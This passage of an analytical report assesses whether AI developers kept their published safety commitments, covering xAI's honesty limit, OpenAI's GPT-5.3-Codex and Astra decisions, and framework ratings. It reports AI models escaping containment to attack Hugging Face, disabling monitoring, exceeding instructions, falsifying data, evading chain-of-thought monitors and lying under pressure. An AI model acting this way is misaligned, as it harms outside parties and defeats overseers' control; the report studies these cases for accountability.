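| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The six signatories in the last row broke the promise, though some had less time to keep it. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute signed at the start and had nearly nine months. Late joiners such as 01.AI and MiniMax may have had little time, since the UK government last added names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

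Critics sometimes count more failures than this. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced on 19 February that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Its ten included Meta, which had published a framework a week before the summit. The group was also judging whether the frameworks contained everything the signatories had promised. That is a fair question, but answering it takes much more judgement than checking a publication date. A compliance record should therefore grade publishing on time separately from including the promised content.

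### Anthropic's report on itself

Several of the best-documented breaches come from the company that committed them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
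- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others, without updating the policy.
- In one risk area, it hadn't designed its tests to provide the safety margin it had promised, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic said that all four issues posed minimal risk. The late tests and the missing margin count as broken promises. The new autonomy tasks are a more disputable case, because Anthropic thought the policy was ambiguous about whether it had to update the text. The weak elicitation was probably the most serious issue, since it could have hidden a dangerous ability, whereas running the tests three days late made no obvious difference.

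Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval from three months to six. It argued, reasonably, that rushing makes tests worse. But the same tests would not be late under the new version, so the record has to begin by stating which version was in force at the time.

Self-reporting can make the most open company look like the worst offender. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed further mistakes in its Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) thought moderately better of the company as a result, having expected mistakes at least as bad but not expected Anthropic to choose to reveal them. A fair record of breaches includes who discovered each one, and doesn't treat a company with no reported breaches as one that committed none.

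### xAI's honesty limit

Most of the newer allegations come from the Midas Project, which campaigns for stronger oversight of AI companies, so its quotations are worth checking against the original documents. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two cases involving xAI.

xAI broke its promise to publish by the Seoul deadline. The draft it published in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, which don't set thresholds or explain how a company will stay below them. The fuller version came out in August, six months late. Gallagher gives no explanation from xAI for the delay.

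In the August version, xAI set an unusually clear limit by saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do.

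This promise was also broken, unless xAI can point to words in its framework that exempt coding models. A good reason for an exemption isn't enough if the company thought of it after the test. The later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied in 49% of the test, just inside the limit, so xAI kept its promise that time. (Gallagher calls this figure an honesty rate, but evidently means the share of lies.)

### Google's Deep Think update

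Google promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to run evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model takes longer to reason. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The increase seems material, even though some of it may come from the extra reasoning time.

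When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, it said it had also "conducted additional safety evaluations", which had cleared the model for release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that the public had used a frontier model for seven days before Google published any evaluation of it.

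That may well be what happened, but it doesn't prove a breach. The promise Gallagher quotes is to run evaluations, and Google says it did. Outsiders haven't seen the evaluations, so the grade is "impossible to tell". Google could change it to "kept" by publishing the results and the date of the tests.

Google had faced a similar complaint a year earlier. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an experimental release and published a model card about three weeks later. The delay is hard to call a breach because the 2023 and 2024 commitments set no date for such reports. In both cases, though, the missing report looked acceptable because of a label Google chose, "experimental" or "a mode of an older model".

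### GPT-5.3-Codex and three words in a table

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with California's law on safety frameworks.

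The two sides hardly disagree about what OpenAI had in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a large system for monitoring its staff's use of Codex. But OpenAI wrote that because the system reviews activity after the fact, it doesn't prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use. If the duty applied, OpenAI came close to admitting that it hadn't met it.

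OpenAI answered that the duty didn't apply. In a note in the same system card, it said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

The argument depends on the wording of a table in OpenAI's framework, which lists risks in one column and the safeguards required in another. In the risk column, OpenAI wrote that models able to get past its controls could compromise its handling of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It didn't mention autonomy in the safeguards column.

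OpenAI's reading has some merit, because the only misalignment risk in that row depends on autonomy. A model that isn't autonomous doesn't pose the risk that the safeguard is meant to address.

The critics still have the stronger argument. OpenAI limited the safeguard to large-scale internal use and could have added a condition about autonomy there too. Elsewhere, the framework lists a model's lack of autonomy as one of the claims a company can make in a Safeguards Report. This suggests that if a model has limited autonomy, OpenAI should demonstrate that in a report rather than skip the safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

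Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody has to establish that the model lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks at a computer's command line, along with the judgement of its own experts. The outside evidence is mixed:

- Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages", which supports OpenAI.
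- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of work.
- The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

OpenAI also applied two standards of proof in one document. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability, although it couldn't properly test for it. The two abilities overlap. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model could automate a cyber operation from start to finish, which is close to its own definition of long-range autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have had to apply the safeguards on either reading.

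The Midas Project had asked whether the safeguards were in place, and the answer was mostly no. In its note, OpenAI shifted the question to what it had meant when it wrote the framework in April 2025. Outsiders can't check a company's intention the way they can compare its text with its conduct, and the only witnesses to this one work for the company accused. Any developer with a loosely written framework could defend itself the same way. As the Midas Project pointed out, OpenAI could easily have clarified the text before the launch.

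Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A safety framework isn't a contract, but reading its unclear passages the same way would be useful, because it would give companies a reason to write clearly. It would also be fair, since the company alone chose the wording.

The case is disputed, so a good record would show the result under both readings. If the critics are right about the text, OpenAI broke its promise. If OpenAI is right, no one can tell whether it did, because nobody had a reliable test for the ability the duty depended on. An outsider cannot mark the promise as kept under either reading. California's attorney general, who could investigate, would not tell Nolan whether the office was doing so.

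Five months later, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), that at least one of them looked "awfully like" it met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which triggers the halt in development. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, thought so too. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from state attorneys general, quotes press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that in earlier tests someone or something had disconnected the monitoring systems. It says OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law.

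These are still allegations, and the attorneys general relied on journalists for the warning signs. A successful break-in also doesn't meet the Critical threshold by itself. Here too, outsiders can't tell whether those models had reached the threshold in July, because they don't have OpenAI's capability results for them.

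## Whether a commitment changed a decision: OpenAI's Astra model

A company can keep a promise that has no effect on what it does. Suppose Halden runs its four weeks of test attacks while its engineers are still building the billing system, and starts selling the model when both are finished. It kept its promise, but it would have launched on the same day without it. Its compliance record would look the same if the tests had delayed a launch that was otherwise ready.

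Influence is harder to judge than compliance, because it depends on what the company would have done without the promise, and nobody can observe that. Five signs make it more likely that a promise had an influence:

1. **The rule came first and was specific.** A company can't have been following a rule it wrote afterwards, and a rule to "act responsibly" fits almost any decision.
2. **Following it was costly.** A company needs a reason to give up revenue or research time, and the rule may be that reason.
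3. **Other motives explain the act less well.** Fear of a lawsuit or an unfinished product can also delay a launch.
4. **The company acted differently where no rule applied.** If it takes the same precautions with models the rule doesn't cover, the rule probably isn't the cause.
5. **Internal records agree.** Launch plans and minutes from the time would show whether staff cited the rule, and what they had intended to do before it came up.

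### Putting odds on influence

Odds make it easy to see how far evidence should move an opinion. Suppose a rule seems as likely to affect a company's decisions as not, which makes the odds one to one. The company then pauses a training run. If a pause is 60% likely when the rule affects decisions and 30% likely when it doesn't, the pause doubles the odds to two to one, a probability of about 67% that the rule affects decisions.

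These numbers are invented, but they show that the 30% matters as much as the 60%. Suppose the company has recently had an embarrassing accident that would make most companies pause. The chance of a pause without the rule might then be 55%, and the odds would rise only to 60 to 55, or about 52%. An outsider would learn almost nothing about the rule from the pause. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed an accident of this kind.

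### From the Hugging Face break-in to Astra's release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI's production safeguards were off as part of the test procedure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

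Astra was not involved, but OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let the runs resume one by one under new controls.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it told the public the next day. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

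On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, along with a "significant number" of Astra workloads, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.

The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

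OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time from 20 September to 1 October. In its November account, OpenAI attributed the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI delayed a successor called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

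### When the August pause began

The two-week pause is the best-known part of this story, and many people treat it as the moment a safety framework stopped a leading AI company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety, and notes that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold.

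The dates don't fit that account very well. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense but said the large run "remains on hold". If the pause had ended by then, it must have begun by about 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI may already have suspected what the tests would show, and "two weeks" may be approximate. But on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its infrastructure.

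OpenAI's other statements are less clear. It told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", while its post that day gave both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. These statements can all be true, because the safeguards cover more than the pause. But OpenAI has not given a start date for the pause, which would do more to show what caused it than any of the company's explanations.

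### What the tests found

The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, using figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking software of the kind OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
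| Trying to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Following instructions to reshape its written reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, though OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model remembered old flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled.

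The most important evidence came from longer trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked it to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

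OpenAI had some room to argue that Astra's results fell short of Critical. A model reaches that threshold if it produces working exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, and these trials covered only one browser and one operating system. A model also reaches it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal, which is closer to what Astra did. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical. In February, in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, it had read an arguably unclear passage of the framework in its own favour, so the Astra rating is some evidence that it took the threshold more seriously in August.

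#### Whether Astra stays within its limits

The safeguard results are more mixed. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI did find some in its own searches, where it had the advantage of seeing the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and says it added protections against them.

OpenAI also restricted what ordinary users can get from Astra. Under the standard safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of requests to write a sample exploit, compared with 92% for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

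Astra never attacked the forbidden targets in OpenAI's honeypot test, but the UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a similar test. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so the institute isn't sure it would do the same in reality. The accidental internet connection is plausible, though, because Anthropic had reported the same mistake.

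Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not treat such low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had so little time and Astra's output often included statements that it was being tested.

The last row of the table shows a problem for OpenAI's monitoring. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, alongside its actions. Astra is much better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, and when OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. It doesn't state the limit, so outsiders can't tell when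 a future model has passed it.

### What the monitoring cost

OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% "of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. Constantin overstates the overhead by calling it "a fifth of the machine", because the 20% applies only to monitored inference. If OpenAI used 100 units of computing in total and 40 went to monitored inference, the monitoring would add 8 units, not 20.

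That is still a lot to spend on monitoring, and OpenAI says the cost varies considerably between workloads. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI monitors reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it monitors all tool use. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security controls, but gave no figure. It warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

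The measures were costly, but a company recovering from a break-in might have paid for many of them anyway, so their cost alone doesn't show that the framework mattered.

### Whether OpenAI followed the Critical rule

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified a standard for safeguards and security, and it must have sufficient safeguards in place when it resumes. The table compares each of OpenAI's actions with what it had written in the framework.

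| OpenAI's act in 2026 | What the framework asked for |
|---|---|
| Two-week training pause, probably begun by 4 August | No halt, because OpenAI hadn't yet linked any model to Critical |
| 7 August: pause of Astra work that fell short of new controls | Extra safeguards if OpenAI forecast that Astra would reach Critical; a halt if it had |
| 18 August: largest run on hold, smaller work continuing | The same |
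| 28 August: large run restarted | Allowed once OpenAI had specified Critical standards and had sufficient safeguards |
| 1 September: Critical rating confirmed, safeguards declared sufficient | A decision by OpenAI's leaders on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| 3 September: release with a system card | Publication of test results, reasons and safeguards |
| 20 September to 1 October: second pause | A review if there was evidence that safeguards weren't working |
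| 28 September: GPT-6.1 Astra delayed | No release without sufficient safeguards |

Taken literally, "halt further development" means stopping all work on Astra. OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its new requirements and continued the rest.

OpenAI could defend this in two ways. First, it could say that the halt didn't yet apply on 7 August, because it had only failed to rule out Critical. The framework does require safeguards, but no halt, for models "forecasted to reach" that level. However, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. This defence also no longer applies from the time OpenAI believed that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI announced that belief on 1 September, but it hasn't said when its staff formed it.

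OpenAI could also argue that it had already specified the standard. On 7 August it listed new controls. If that list counted as the standard, the halt could have ended within a day of starting, because OpenAI only has to write a standard down.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI had a Critical standard before it needed one. It had expected to update its framework by then but never did. In August it said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, so it was writing the standard while applying it, and an important model depended on the result. OpenAI has since described many of the controls, but it doesn't seem to have published a Critical standard with pass criteria that others could check.

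OpenAI also judged whether it had met that standard. Its Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal report, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient for release. The outside testers examined Astra's abilities and behaviour, and the red-teaming firms attacked its filters. None of them reported checking whether OpenAI had stopped the work it said it had, or whether the training environment was secure when the large run restarted.

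On the available evidence, it is disputed whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It did if a partial pause counts as a halt, or if the August list of controls was a Critical standard. Otherwise, it broke the promise as soon as it knew that Astra was Critical. The company deserves credit for the safeguards it added during development, most of which its older rules for High models would not have required.

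### Other explanations for the pauses

The break-in is the most serious rival explanation. OpenAI's own models had attacked another company from inside OpenAI's research systems, and the company didn't need a framework to see that training stronger ones in the same environment would be reckless. The break-in explains the two-week pause better than the Critical rule does, and probably explains much of the security work too. It explains less well why OpenAI singled out Astra, which hadn't taken part.

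Public pressure was growing at about the same time. B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* describes a petition from more than 1,000 technology workers for a coordinated slowdown, and a letter from Senator Bernie Sanders urging companies to pause. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Lieu's website, says lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Pressure also came from within OpenAI, where several senior safety employees had left. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause.

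Legal exposure is harder to assess. California can penalise a company that departs from the framework it publishes under state law. For OpenAI this is the Frontier Governance Framework, which it applies to internal models only when the danger comes from a model getting round oversight. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description quite well, so OpenAI's lawyers had reason to worry about a repeat. They had less reason to worry about the Critical rule, which is in the voluntary document.

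A commitment can influence a decision through pressure and law, so these are not always competing explanations. In July, critics were already arguing that the models in the break-in appeared to meet the Critical threshold in OpenAI's own framework. They could argue this only because OpenAI had published the threshold. If OpenAI acted in August partly to avoid another such accusation, the commitment influenced its decision even if nobody at the company felt bound by it.

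The product may also not have been ready. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it hasn't published the original launch date, so outsiders can't estimate how much the delay cost. OpenAI lost little by waiting until 3 September if it had planned to launch early that month, but if it had planned for mid-August, it lost several weeks of sales in a very competitive market.

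A shortage of computing power could explain the September pause but not the August one. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, and a company short of chips has some reason to train less. But the shortage followed Astra's release, and OpenAI attributes the September pause to a specific containment failure.

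The timing in September was also good for publicity, because OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its president was due at the White House for the signing of the accord. But the announcement also came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would normally want a new model to show.

### What companies did without a rule

OpenAI had paused access to a model before without a Critical rating. It reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed kinds of failure that its tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and used what it learned to build new tests. The Critical rule didn't require the pause in late September either, because when safeguards seem to be failing, the framework requires only a review.

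These cases weaken the argument that the framework influenced the decision, because they show that OpenAI sometimes stops when it sees something alarming, whatever the framework requires. The 30% in the earlier calculation should therefore be higher.

Other comparisons suggest that the framework did make a difference. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations three days after agents crashed an internal server in July, when no rule required it to stop. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High in cybersecurity, one level below Astra. It gave them the previous generation's safeguards rather than the stronger set it had built for Astra. The safeguards therefore matched the rating, but Sol and Luna are also less capable than Astra, so a sensible company with no framework might have made a similar, though perhaps less clear-cut, distinction.

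#### Anthropic and Claude Mythos

Anthropic is a useful comparison because its models had also got into other organisations' systems and it faced much of the same pressure in August, but it had removed its pause commitment in February. Anthropic said it didn't need to pause, while OpenAI, which still had a rule about halting, paused. This is what one would expect if written rules made some difference, though two companies are too few to prove it and they were responding to different incidents.

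Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos Preview suggests the opposite. In April 2026 the company withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations, mainly because of its hacking ability. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic presents as its main safety commitment, can't have been the cause, because it had no capability threshold for cyberattacks and didn't require the restriction. The decision could have had a legal reason, since Anthropic's legal framework includes cyber tiers.

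The restriction was at least as drastic as anything OpenAI did with Astra, which went on general sale within a month of the first warning. If one leading company will hold back a dangerous hacking model without a rule requiring it, another might have done so too. A company may also be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

### How much the framework probably mattered

It makes more sense to judge OpenAI's decisions separately than to ask whether "the pause" was due to the framework.

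OpenAI's commitments probably did not cause the two-week training pause. The pause seems to have started before the finding about Astra, and the break-in explains it well, as OpenAI has said.

The framework very likely affected what happened to Astra from 7 August. Within a day of its finding, OpenAI paused work that fell short of the new requirements. It also wrote that it extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use because it had determined that Astra might be Critical. The rule was 16 months old by then and named this kind of ability. If measures like these had a 60% chance of being taken with an influential rule and a 20% chance without one, seeing them would raise the odds that the rule was influential from even to three to one. The 20% could easily be too low, given what Anthropic did with Mythos.

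The large run is harder to judge. OpenAI held it back until new requirements were in place, which roughly matches the Critical rule. But the run was for future versions of Astra, and after the break-in OpenAI would have wanted a safer environment for it anyway. No public evidence ties the September decisions more closely to the framework than to the latest incident.

Internal records could change any of these judgements. The most useful would show Astra's launch plan as of July, the date the training pause began, and the Safety Advisory Group's advice from the first week of August. An auditor could review all three in an afternoon without learning anything about how to build a model.

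OpenAI's next Critical model may be no easier to judge. OpenAI set out guidelines for training runs in September and described further controls in November, but it doesn't seem to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The latest public version dates from April 2025 and sets no standard for a Critical model, although OpenAI has been selling one for three months.

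## What independent ratings measure

Checking a company's promises one at a time is slow, so many people rely on ratings, which condense dozens of judgements into one score or letter. These ratings measure different things, though news reports tend to treat them all as measures of safety. Some raters grade a company's written promises, some count how much it discloses, and some give their opinion of how it behaves, so a company can do well on one rating and badly on another.

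*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but gave Meta only 5%. The SaferAI study scored only the text of safety frameworks. Meta had made more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both results can be right because AI Lab Watch considers a wider range of evidence.

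### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI's study, from December 2025, covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Stelling and colleagues took 65 criteria from risk management in older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four dimensions. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total:

- risk identification: whether the company covers the known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could cause harm
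- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurable thresholds follow from that
- risk treatment: what its safeguards are, and how it knows that they work
- risk governance: who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it

A framework scores 0% for a practice it doesn't mention and 100% if its treatment of that practice is exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

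| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
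| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best existing practices combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

Some of the gaps are industry-wide. No company scored above 10% on searching for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. Eight of the twelve scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk management, and none promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

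The last row of the table, probably the most useful, shows that a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between this combined best and the median is widest in governance, where Stelling and colleagues think good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis the combined best is only 39%, which may mean that nobody has worked out how to do it well.

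Smaller companies supplied some of those best practices. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the researchers consider the frontier. For example, G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 90% for its management risk committee. The leading developers may have something to learn from these companies, or smaller companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so the framework is likely to suit SaferAI's criteria, though G42 may well deserve its third place.

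### How one criterion works

One criterion is whether a company promises to stop development or deployment when it can't meet its own standard for safeguards, and whether it explains how it would do so, including how it would withdraw a model already in use. This criterion is worth 3.25% of the overall score, because it makes up 20% of a group of criteria that accounts for 65% of the risk analysis dimension, which accounts for 25% of the total.

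Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50% on it. Anthropic got credit for promising to pause training and withdraw models, but lost marks because it could use interim measures that it hadn't defined in advance, which left a lot to its managers' discretion. Amazon got 25%. It had repeatedly promised not to deploy a model without appropriate safeguards, but it hadn't promised to stop developing one, and some of its wording covered only public release.

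Other scores on this criterion are harder to defend. xAI got the same 50% as Anthropic and OpenAI, although it wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which is the sort of wording the researchers say they mark down. Google DeepMind got 10%. METR considered a similar question in the same month and drew the opposite conclusion from the same documents. It counted Google DeepMind as having a condition for halting development and xAI as not having one.

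The weighting also gives a commitment to pause less influence than its place in public debate would suggest. Anthropic's 50% on the pause criterion added about 1.6 points to its total, while its 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, on a criterion about oversight from outside the board, added about 1.9. Without any promise to pause, Anthropic would have lost only those 1.6 points, but that would have been enough to put OpenAI first.

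### Scores for replaced texts

Anthropic removed most of that pause commitment two months after the study came out. SaferAI had rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic lists five newer versions up to July 2026. Subtracting the points for the pause wouldn't bring the old score up to date, because other parts of the policy changed too. Anthropic also dropped a promise to notify the US government, which had helped it score 90% for sharing information, but it added outside reviews and regular reports on overall risk.

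Google DeepMind has also replaced its rated text with version 3.1. OpenAI's 2025 framework is still its latest public version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so anyone quoting Anthropic's 34% should give its date and check the newer figure.

An old score can still help readers see what a rewrite changed. Stelling and colleagues rescored two companies that changed their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" show such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had given doubling as an example of a substantial acceleration in AI research, then removed that figure. The researchers objected partly because neither company had explained its changes, whereas Anthropic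 later published its reasons at length.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI policy, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Besides safety frameworks, the domains are:

- risk assessment, which covers the testing that companies actually did
- current harms, including safety benchmarks, incidents and military use
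- existential safety, meaning plans to control AI that matches or exceeds people
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), against fixed standards. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

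The table also includes the overall grades from the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which came out in December 2025.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
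| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

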